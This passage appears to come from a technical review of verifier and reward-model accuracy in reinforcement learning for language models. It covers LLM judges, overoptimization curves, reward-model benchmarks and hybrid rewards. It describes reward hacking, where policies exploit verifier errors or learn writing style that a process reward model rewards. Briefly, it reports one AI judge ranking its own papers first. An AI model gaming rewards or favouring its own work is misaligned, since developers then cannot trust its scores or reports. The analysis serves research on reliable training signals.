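This kind of correction only fixes an average, so it doesn't identify which accepted rollouts were wrong. On the task with a 1% pass rate, 85% of the rollouts that score 1.12 are still mistakes. The correction also assumes that one pair of error rates fits every question. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates for their mislabeled data, but it still didn't recover the lost accuracy, because no single rate can describe an answer key that is right on some questions and reversed on others.

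Exploitable errors violate the assumption in another way. In the example with the rare wrong pattern, the backward correction with the true average rates would give correct answers an average reward of 1 and the rare pattern 1.64, so the exploit would still get the highest average reward. Gupta and Joshi found no study that tested either correction against this kind of error.

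## How the accuracy of language-model judges changes with difficulty

In most of the experiments above, researchers set a verifier's error rates by hand and kept them the same however hard the task was. A language-model judge's error rates vary, and Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how they change with the problem, the model that wrote the solution, and the judge's own ability to solve the problem.

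Zhou and colleagues used 14 open-weight models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model attempted 4,444 problems 64 times. The problems came from 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model then judged solutions from all 15 models, usually four correct and four wrong solutions per model for each problem. The judge received the problem and the solution but no answer key, wrote out its reasoning, and ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect. The researchers used the answer key only to grade these verdicts. They did not train any policy against the judges, so the judges' error rates all describe fixed sets of outputs.

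They define a problem's difficulty as the average pass rate of the 15 solvers. Each problem therefore has the same difficulty for every solver, so a problem that counts as hard may still be easy for the strongest one.

### Correct answers to hard problems

Judges from every model family rejected more correct answers as problems got harder. Zhou and colleagues split the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. Gupta and Joshi report a false negative rate of 49.0% in the hardest group and 0.6% in the easiest. These rates appear to describe GPT-4o, the judge whose false negatives Zhou and colleagues analyzed in detail. The share of wrong answers that judges rejected showed no consistent trend with difficulty.

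Hard tasks produce few correct rollouts, and a judge with a true positive rate of 0.51 rejects about half of them. With 16 rollouts per group and a pass rate of 1%, a perfect verifier rewards one correct rollout about every six groups, while this judge rewards one about every twelve.

### Judging by solving

A judge without an answer key tends to work out its own answer and compare it with the one given. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, and the bags match if he returns either of the two that share a color, so the answer is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B got this right. GPT-4o, as the judge, agreed that two of the six outcomes were favorable, but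 then gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected the solution.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to look for solving mistakes in GPT-4o's written reasoning. On hard problems, it found them in 39.1% of the false negatives. Faulty solving is therefore a large cause, but more than half of the false negatives need another explanation.

Some of the false negatives may be sound judgments. In this study, a solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the key. A solver that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and if a judge rejects one of these correct guesses for its poor reasoning, the rejection is counted as a false negative. Lucky guesses make up a larger share of correct answers on hard questions than on easy ones.

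Wrong answer keys have a similar effect. Solvers who give the right answer are marked wrong, so the pass rate drops and the problem is classed among the hardest. A judge that rejects the keyed answer is then marked wrong too. Experts sometimes write wrong keys. According to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026), physicists who tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research problems first scored it at almost 90%, then found errors in their own solutions and raised the score to 49 out of 50.

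### A formula for solving and comparing

Zhou and colleagues describe this mechanism in words, but it is simple enough to write as a formula. Let s be the probability that the judge solves the problem. Let c be the probability that the judge's answer matches the policy's when both are wrong. The judge accepts whatever agrees with its own answer, so its true positive rate is s, its false positive rate is (1 − s) × c, and

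J = s − (1 − s) × c

On open-ended problems where the judge and the policy rarely make the same mistake, c is close to zero and J is about equal to the judge's own pass rate. If their mistakes always coincide, c is 1, and J is positive only if the judge solves the problem more than half the time. When a model judges its own outputs, c may be close to 1.

When there are few possible answers, J can be negative. Suppose a judge always gets a three-option question wrong. It rejects every correct answer but accepts about half of the wrong ones, because a solver that is also wrong picks the same option as the judge about half the time. J is then −0.5, and training against this judge would teach the policy to avoid the right answer. With ten options, J would be −0.11. Zhou and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why judges did worse than chance on hard problems in ordinary language, some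 of which have only three options.

### Stronger solvers make errors that are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues' second main finding is that judges are more likely to accept a wrong solution when a stronger model wrote it. To compare solvers fairly, they used only problems on which every solver had made at least one error, and took one wrong solution from each. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three subject areas. In most cases they accepted more than 70% of correct solutions, and this rate rose somewhat with stronger solvers.

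Weak models often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or never give a final answer. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that an even prime plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case among the even sums and got a probability of 100%. A judge can catch this contradiction without being able to solve the problem. Such obvious errors became rarer as solvers got stronger. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so its solution contains no obvious error for the judge to notice.

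The drop from 68% to 17% may exaggerate the effect a little. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same model family, and Lu and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that judges are particularly effective on solutions from other families. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more for a strong solver, because more of its apparent errors are actually correct answers. But neither factor is likely to explain a pattern that holds for almost every judge.

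A judge's J can therefore fall as the policy improves during training, whereas Rad and colleagues' learning equation treats J as constant. Suppose a policy starts with a pass rate of 10%, like Llama-3.1-8B, and ends with one of 50%, like Qwen3-32B. Even if the Qwen2.5-72B judge accepts every correct solution, J falls from 0.68 to 0.17. Reward precision still rises from 26% to 55%, because there are more correct solutions to reward. A developer who tracked only precision would think the judge was improving, even though it had become much worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

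This extrapolates from two different models to two stages of one policy. The decline could be steeper in an actual training run, because training against a judge favors the errors the judge misses. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

### How much a better judge helps

Zhou and colleagues compare judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of wrong answers rejected. It converts directly into Youden's index:

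J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, with average pass rates of 40–50%, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's own pass rate. On hard problems, with average pass rates of 10–30%, it leveled off at around 0.65 (a J of about 0.30). In the easier half of the hard range, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7.

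| Judge | Outputs judged | Reported result | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Easiest quarter of problems | Accepts 99.4% of correct answers | at most 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | Hardest quarter of problems | Accepts 51% of correct answers | at most 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics by Llama-3.1-8B | Accepts 32% of wrong answers | at most 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics by Qwen3-32B | Accepts 83% of wrong answers | at most 0.17 |
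| Qwen3-32B | Medium mathematics, all solvers | Balanced accuracy about 0.75 | about 0.50 |
| Strongest judges | Hard mathematics, all solvers | Balanced accuracy about 0.65 | about 0.30 |

Where only one of the two acceptance rates is known, the table gives an upper limit on J, because J cannot exceed the true positive rate or one minus the false positive rate. The last two rows average over solutions from all 15 solvers, so J would probably be lower for a strong policy.

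Results on the medium problems also show that judges do not fully use their ability to solve problems. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems. If it had judged by solving each one and comparing final answers, its J would have been at least 0.6 by the formula above, even if all its mistakes had matched the policy's. Its actual J was about 0.5. The likely reason is that a judge also reads the solution, and a fluent but wrong argument can lead it to accept a wrong answer. A prompt requiring the judge to solve the problem first did not remove either main trend.

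Even on easy problems, being able to solve a problem isn't enough to make a model an accurate judge. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 0.1.

Zhou and colleagues then used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters, keeping only the solutions each judge accepted. The share of kept solutions that are correct is the reward precision. Here they measured difficulty by each solver's own pass rate, the measure that matters most for training. On hard problems, filtering with either judge raised the share of correct solutions by 10 percentage points or less. The gains were also small for strong solvers.

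The plateau may not be a permanent limit on judging. Even the best judge in the study solved only about 60% of the hard problems, so the study has no data on judges that can solve nearly all of them. Models such as GPT-6 Astra now solve problems far harder than those in these benchmarks. If a judge's accuracy still depends on its ability to solve the problems, the plateau should move to harder problems as models improve. But the policy usually improves too, which makes its errors harder to catch.

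### Judges that reason longer

Zhou and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict, whereas the judges in the main experiment wrote fairly short explanations. The two models also rejected more correct answers on hard problems and missed more errors by strong solvers. Unlike the other judges, they caught fewer wrong answers as problems got harder, so both of their error rates rose. The formula predicts this for a judge that actually solves the problem and compares answers, since a lower s reduces the true positive rate and raises the false positive rate. In mathematics, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without extended reasoning showed the same two main trends as the smaller judges.

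Xu and colleagues' Qwen3-4B model, which caught only 12.5% of its own errors on olympiad problems, cannot have had a J above 0.125.

A more recent comparison seems to contradict the plateau, because the choice of judge mattered a great deal on hard items. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pairs of answers in which one had a planted flaw. On the full set, most judges picked the better answer more than 90% of the time in most conditions. On 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong, accuracy varied widely, with a gap of 80 percentage points between the best and worst judges at noticing invented facts.

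Here, though, "hard" means that the flaw is difficult to spot. Good models can answer many of the questions, such as grade-school word problems. Picking items that some judge failed also guarantees a few low scores. The closest parallel in Zhou and colleagues' data is the easy problems, where judges that could all find the answer still differed in how well they caught errors.

Judges' overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well they detected missing qualifications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy on the 245 pairs, at 89.7%, but scored only 59.2% on pairs with this flaw, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 70.5%. Li and colleagues found the same mismatch on 139 pairs built without reference to the judges' errors, where the two judges best at noticing omissions were among the bottom three overall. J cannot be calculated from these scores because a judge that chooses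 between two answers has no separate true and false positive rates.

Comparing final answers also cannot verify a proof, because a proof can reach the required conclusion through an invalid step. Hard2Verify, a benchmark by Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), therefore tests judges on each step of solutions to open-ended frontier mathematics problems. Developers cannot count on several judges to correct each other's errors, either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

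### Research proposals, where no answer key exists

A research proposal has no final answer to work out, and even experts disagree about its quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, their preferences agreed with the other pair's only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with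 the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

The models' accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%, where chance is 50%. Claude Fable 5 did best and was the only model clearly helped by more reasoning, rising from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the benchmark gives little evidence about which of the other models is better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

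These accuracies don't give a J directly either, but they can be converted to an equivalent one. Given one correct and one incorrect output, a yes-or-no verifier ranks the correct one higher with probability (1 + J) / 2, if ties are broken at random. An accuracy of 60% therefore corresponds to a J of 0.20, and the researchers' 77% to a J of 0.54. Both figures are for pairs with a clear difference in quality, and a policy's rollouts on one task would often be closer in quality.

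Fable 5 did worst on pairs of proposals written for the same prompt, which are the kind a GRPO judge compares. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs from different prompts, and its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs from the same prompt. Baig and colleagues attribute this to models giving too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the prompt, despite instructions not to. Hiding the prompt raised the models' accuracy on same-prompt pairs by 17 points. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but a judge with this bias would reward proposals for restating the question.

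A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The labels also reflect the researchers' preferences, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have produced better research.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) has models judge each research proposal separately, so its results can be converted into J. With a standard prompt, Llama-3.3-70B accepted every proposal that experts considered sound but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones, for a J of 0.05. With a harsher prompt, the same model rejected 55.6% of the unsound proposals and accepted 74.4% of the sound ones, which raised J to 0.30.

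Finished research may be no easier to judge. Inc. Russia reports on a Carnegie Mellon study in which nine AI systems wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems. One of the nine, GPT-6 Astra, also judged all 135 papers against strict criteria, and its assessments placed its own papers first. Scientists agreed with its assessments of scientific quality in about two thirds of cases.

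## Learned reward models under optimization

The judges in the previous section evaluated fixed sets of outputs. Learned reward models have a longer record under optimization, because developers trained language models against them before automatic checks became common. That record shows how training a policy to maximize an initially useful score can eventually make its outputs worse.

### From comparisons to scores

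Developers start with a prompt, two outputs, and a label for the better one. The label may come from a person, an automatic check, or a language model, which may be following a constitution. The reward model is usually itself a language model, changed so that it outputs one number, r, for a prompt and an output. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into the probability that the first output is the better one:

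P(1 beats 2) = exp(r_1) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2))

Training lowers the average of the following loss over all labeled pairs:

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen output leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 10 to all of them leaves it unchanged. A score of 3 therefore has no fixed meaning, and a reward model has no true or false positive rate until somebody picks a threshold. For this reason, benchmarks usually report accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the better output gets the highest score.

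The loss also doesn't depend on why one output scores higher than another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example in which longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns that length is good. Because the data contained no answers that were too long, the reward model keeps scoring longer answers higher past the point where length helps. A policy trained against it will then produce answers that are too long. Optimization moves the policy toward whatever scores highest, and so away from the outputs the reward model was trained on.

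### Peak and decline

Finding out when this starts to do harm requires knowing the true reward at every stage of optimization, and human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs with this "gold" model and used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a GPT-3 policy against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

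They used two methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. For both, they measured how far the outputs had moved from those of the initial policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed two curves:

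best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. In both curves, the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The whole gain is gone at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. A developer who sees only the proxy score cannot tell when training has reached either point.

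Larger proxies had a smaller β, and in reinforcement learning α hardly depended on the proxy's size. With α fixed, reducing β by a third, from α/2 to α/3, moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 7.4 and increases the gain at the peak by about 80%. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. At a given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was no higher with a KL penalty than without it, so the penalty only worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

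Random noise alone does not explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Then each point of proxy score brings, on average, this much gold score:

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The fraction is never negative, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would not fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the observed fall mostly to the proxy's failures on outputs unlike its training data. The experiments with artificial noise showed a similar contrast between random and exploitable errors.

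Their equation also suggests that collecting new comparisons during training and fitting a new reward model would help. If α and β stay the same each time, splitting a run into k such rounds adds β × d × log k to the final gold score and moves the peak k times as far out. Gao and colleagues expect this to fail once k gets too large.

These curves describe average scores on general instructions, so they cannot show whether the decline comes sooner on hard tasks. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same distance. None of the policies was capable enough to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and Gao and colleagues caution that the curves may not hold for policies that are.

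Later work found the same pattern in other settings. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these algorithms, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-n selection among attempts to repair real software. When they trained the reward model on fewer than 5,000 attempts, choosing among more candidates could lower the share of problems solved. With over 20,000 training attempts, more candidates generally helped. Adding candidates makes it more likely that a wrong attempt gets an unusually high score and is selected.

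### Scores on hard comparisons

Early benchmarks often paired an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well by detecting the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) removed this shortcut by using the same model, GPT-4o, to generate both answers in most pairs. It also includes each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting.

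In one of their examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". A longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made guessing harder by mixing one correct answer with three wrong ones. Its 1,865 prompts are mostly unpublished questions from real users. The table shows the results of the reward model with the highest average score in each paper.

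| Test | Reward model | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, correct answer is more elaborate | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 89.0% |
| RM-Bench, same style | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 74.7% |
| RM-Bench, wrong answer is more elaborate | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 46.6% |
| The same, mathematics only | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 28.4% |
| The same, code only | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 30.7% |
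| RewardBench 2, mathematics | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 77.6% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 66.3% |
| RewardBench 2, safety | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 96.7% |

An accuracy of 28.4% corresponds to a J of −0.43, using the same conversion as for research proposals. If wrong solutions were always more elaborate than correct ones, training against this reward model would make the policy worse at mathematics. A policy's real rollouts vary less in style, so the 74.7% figure is probably closer to what training would involve. The precise instructions are constraints such as avoiding the letter "u". Reward models did worst on these, even though a short program can check them.

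The RM-Bench scores date from 2024 and the RewardBench 2 scores from 2025, and newer models have improved on them. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) describes RewardBench 2 as approaching saturation and provides a harder set in which judges must compare several responses to the same detailed instructions. In all these benchmarks, "hard" means that the better output is difficult to identify. None of them sorts prompts by a policy's pass rate.

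### Benchmark scores and training results

A reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it selects among answers much better than it predicts the quality of a policy trained against it. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from one policy, and the models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the accuracy of the chosen answers. The team then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. The worst reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones.

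Reward models built from a different base model than the policy often failed to improve it at all, even when they had top scores. Reward models trained on different prompts had the same problem to a lesser degree. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model, rather than use the top model itself.

Other benchmarks predict training results no better. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and PPO results, but they tested only four reward models and the p-value was 0.07. In the same comparison, the correlation for the original RewardBench was 0.21. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and training results among the best reward models. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests agreement with individual users' preferences,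 the best of three benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results.

Benchmarks test reward models on other models' outputs, so they can favor a reward model that is less accurate on the outputs of the policy being trained. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from a public dataset. The one trained only on the policy's outputs correctly ranked 66.0% of pairs of the policy's initial outputs and 63.0% of pairs from the public dataset. The one trained only on public outputs correctly ranked 58.7% and 76.2%, so a benchmark built from the public outputs would pick it over the first.

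Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) add in *Aletheia* that, for code, pairwise accuracy reveals little about how well a verifier judges near-correct programs. They built lists of programs in which one passes every test and the hardest incorrect ones pass 70–90% of them. They scored verifiers partly on whether they could rank the whole list, since training uses the rewards of all rollouts and not just the best. Training the verifier to reason at length before judging helped especially on the lists with near-correct programs.

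### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

Even perfect accuracy on the policy's own outputs doesn't guarantee fast learning, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the gradient depends on the distances between them. Suppose a reward model scores gibberish at −1, a mediocre answer at 0.50 and an excellent one at 0.51. The ranking is perfect, but if the policy never writes gibberish, its answers all earn nearly the same reward.

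Razin and colleagues measure this by reward variance, the variance of the reward over the outputs the policy is likely to produce for a prompt. They prove that the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

So if the variance falls a thousandfold, the minimum time rises tenfold. They also prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each output, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow in cases where training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate model gives a high reward to one good output and gets the order of nearly everything else wrong.

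They tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using another reward model as the ground truth. They built the perfectly accurate but slow reward model by squeezing the true scores together while keeping their order. Its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five imperfect reward models, and training against it increased the true reward much more slowly. During the first couple of epochs, training against one imperfect reward model even increased the true reward more than training against the ground truth itself, which had a variance of 0.26.

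After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations are based on a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but slow to train against, so the negative correlation may not generalize. In longer runs accuracy mattered more, because the gains from the imperfect reward models leveled off sooner and could reverse.

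The main experiments used RLOO, which does not divide rewards by their standard deviation. GRPO does, so if a reward model shrinks all the reward differences within a group by the same factor, the division reverses this, and the shrinkage should matter less. But the division also magnifies reward differences between rollouts of equal quality.

On a hard task, even a perfect verifier gives rewards with low variance. If the pass rate is p, the variance of a correct-or-wrong reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 1%. A reward model that scored better failures above worse ones would add variance on hard tasks, where correct-or-wrong rewards have almost none.

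Reward variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four public reward models and several policies. The least accurate reward model had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it raised its own score the most but did not produce a matching increase in the true reward.

According to Gupta and Joshi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) also found a mismatch between a judge's accuracy and the quality of the policies trained with it. Their judge, which grades answers against a checklist, was less accurate on RewardBench than specialized reward models but trained better policies. This could be because its scores on the policy's outputs were more spread out, or because the checklist was harder to exploit.

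### The highest scores set the ceiling on selection

Razin and colleagues show that when a reward model is used to select an answer rather than train a policy, perfect accuracy is enough to guarantee that best-of-n is optimal. With an imperfect reward model, adding more candidates eventually stops helping. The limit depends on the ROC curve, which plots a verifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the acceptance threshold moves. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result from *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) that the part of this curve near a false positive rate of zero caps the accuracy that selection can reach.

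The reason follows from the formula for reward precision. Dividing its top and bottom by the false positive rate gives

precision = p × L / (p × L + 1 − p), where L = TPR / FPR

L is the rate at which correct answers score above a threshold, divided by the rate at which incorrect answers do. Choosing the best of more candidates amounts to raising that threshold, so with enough candidates only the value of L at the very top of the score range matters. For 95% of the selected answers to be correct, L must be 19 when the model's pass rate is 50% and about 1,900 when it is 1%.

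In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) report enough data to estimate how far a real reward model is from this. They collected 750 answers to 250 mathematics problems, chosen because they were difficult or had answers in awkward formats, and scored the answers with AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. The last three columns are calculated from the reported error rates, assuming they would be the same on a task with a 1% pass rate.

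| Lowest accepted score | True positive rate | False positive rate | J | L | Reward precision at a 1% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 | 2.0 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 0.50 | 3.1 | 3.0% |
| 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 | 3.4 | 3.4% |

J is highest at a threshold of 3, while precision keeps rising as the threshold gets stricter, so a developer would pick different thresholds for training and for selection. If the pass rate is 1%, none of the thresholds shown gives a usable filter, because more than 96% of the accepted answers would be wrong at each one.

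The best rule-based checker in the same test accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. But the sample contained only about 365 wrong answers, so a checker with a true false positive rate of 0.8% could still have made no errors on it. At a 1% pass rate, that false positive rate would give a reward precision of 46%. Measuring the part of the curve that matters on hard tasks takes thousands of wrong answers. Dorner and colleagues make the related point that measurements with few candidates cannot predict where selection will level off.

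A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on which wrong answers are in the test set. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, AceMath-7B-RM accepted 61% of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones when the wrong answers were corrupted versions of correct ones. The wrong answers in the table were language models' real attempts at the problems, and at the strictest threshold shown, the same reward model accepted about the same share of correct answers but 18% of the wrong ones.

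Two verifiers that are equally good at picking the best attempt can produce very different results in training, because training uses the whole range of scores. Shum and colleagues compared two reward models on software problems. Using them to pick the best attempt raised the share of problems solved by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, the first model led to steady improvement and the second led to collapse.

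The first verifier scored a random successful attempt above a random failed one with probability 0.764, and the second with probability 0.669. These probabilities are the areas under their ROC curves, equivalent to a J of about 0.53 and 0.34. The first was also better calibrated, with scores that differed from the actual chance of success by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.210 for the second. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Random errors at a J of 0.34 should only slow learning, so the collapse suggests that the policy learned to exploit the second verifier's errors, or that this verifier got worse as the policy changed.

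### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution instead of only the finished output. This is appealing on hard tasks because the model can distinguish a rollout with nine sound steps and a mistake in the tenth from one that went wrong immediately, while an answer check gives both zero. A process reward model can also give a lower score to a correct answer that rests on faulty reasoning, which outcome-based scoring cannot do, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out.

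However, the step labels are harder to get right. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large public set of human judgments on solution steps, are wrong. A step can also look like good mathematics without being valid. Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with GRPO against a process reward model and then rephrased the policy's solutions. According to the survey, the rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of what the policy had learned was writing style. The same reward model had resisted attacks that searched for high-scoring text by following its gradients, so passing such a test does not guarantee that a reward model is safe to train against.

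Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) saw a more severe failure when they used a process reward model's score as the reward for the whole solution. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 71.11% to 31.16% for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. A vague goal did not cause the collapse, because each problem has a single correct answer that a simple program can check. Agrawal and colleagues avoided it by using the process reward model only when every rollout in a group had failed the answer check, in which case the answer check gives no gradient.

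### Bounding the learned score with a hard check

Tao and colleagues' method, HERO, combines the two signals in every group. A rule-based checker first sorts the rollouts into accepted and rejected. Within each set, HERO rescales the reward model's scores to a number s between 0 for the lowest and 1 for the highest. The reward is then

rejected rollouts: −a + 2a × s

accepted rollouts: 1 − b + 2b × s

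With a and b both at 0.05, rejected rollouts receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model can change the order of rollouts within each group but cannot rank a rejected rollout above an accepted one. HERO also gives up to twice the normal weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary most.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems with each kind of reward. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks where a program can check the answers, and on two where GPT-4o compared the answers with a reference.

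| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check benchmarks | Hard-to-check benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Easy to check | Rule | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Hard to check | Rule | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |

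When the training answers were hard to check, the rule rejected most rollouts, and the policy trained with it ended slightly below its starting point on the easy-to-check benchmarks. Training with the reward model worked better there, and HERO improved on that by less than 2 points. HERO's gains were largest when the rule was reliable on the training problems.

Most of the benefit came from ranking the rollouts that the rule rejected. On one of the hard-to-check benchmarks, the rule alone gave 62.2%. Adding the learned score to only the accepted rollouts raised this to 65.2%, adding it to only the rejected ones raised it to 68.4%, and adding it to both raised it to 73.2%. This fits the argument about reward variance.

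The bound protects less than it seems to when every rollout in a group fails, as happens in most groups on hard tasks. GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which would scale rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 back up to full size, so the reward model alone would determine which failures are reinforced. Tao and colleagues' runs on 2,000 problems did not have this problem, but they were short compared with the runs in which Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall.

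Shum and colleagues use a looser bound for software repair. Their reward model, SWE-RM, reads the whole attempt and estimates the probability s that it solved the problem. An attempt that passes the tests earns 1 + s, a finished attempt that fails them earns s, and an unfinished one earns s − 0.5. SWE-RM's confident mistakes can therefore raise a failed attempt's reward as high as a passing one's, but no higher.

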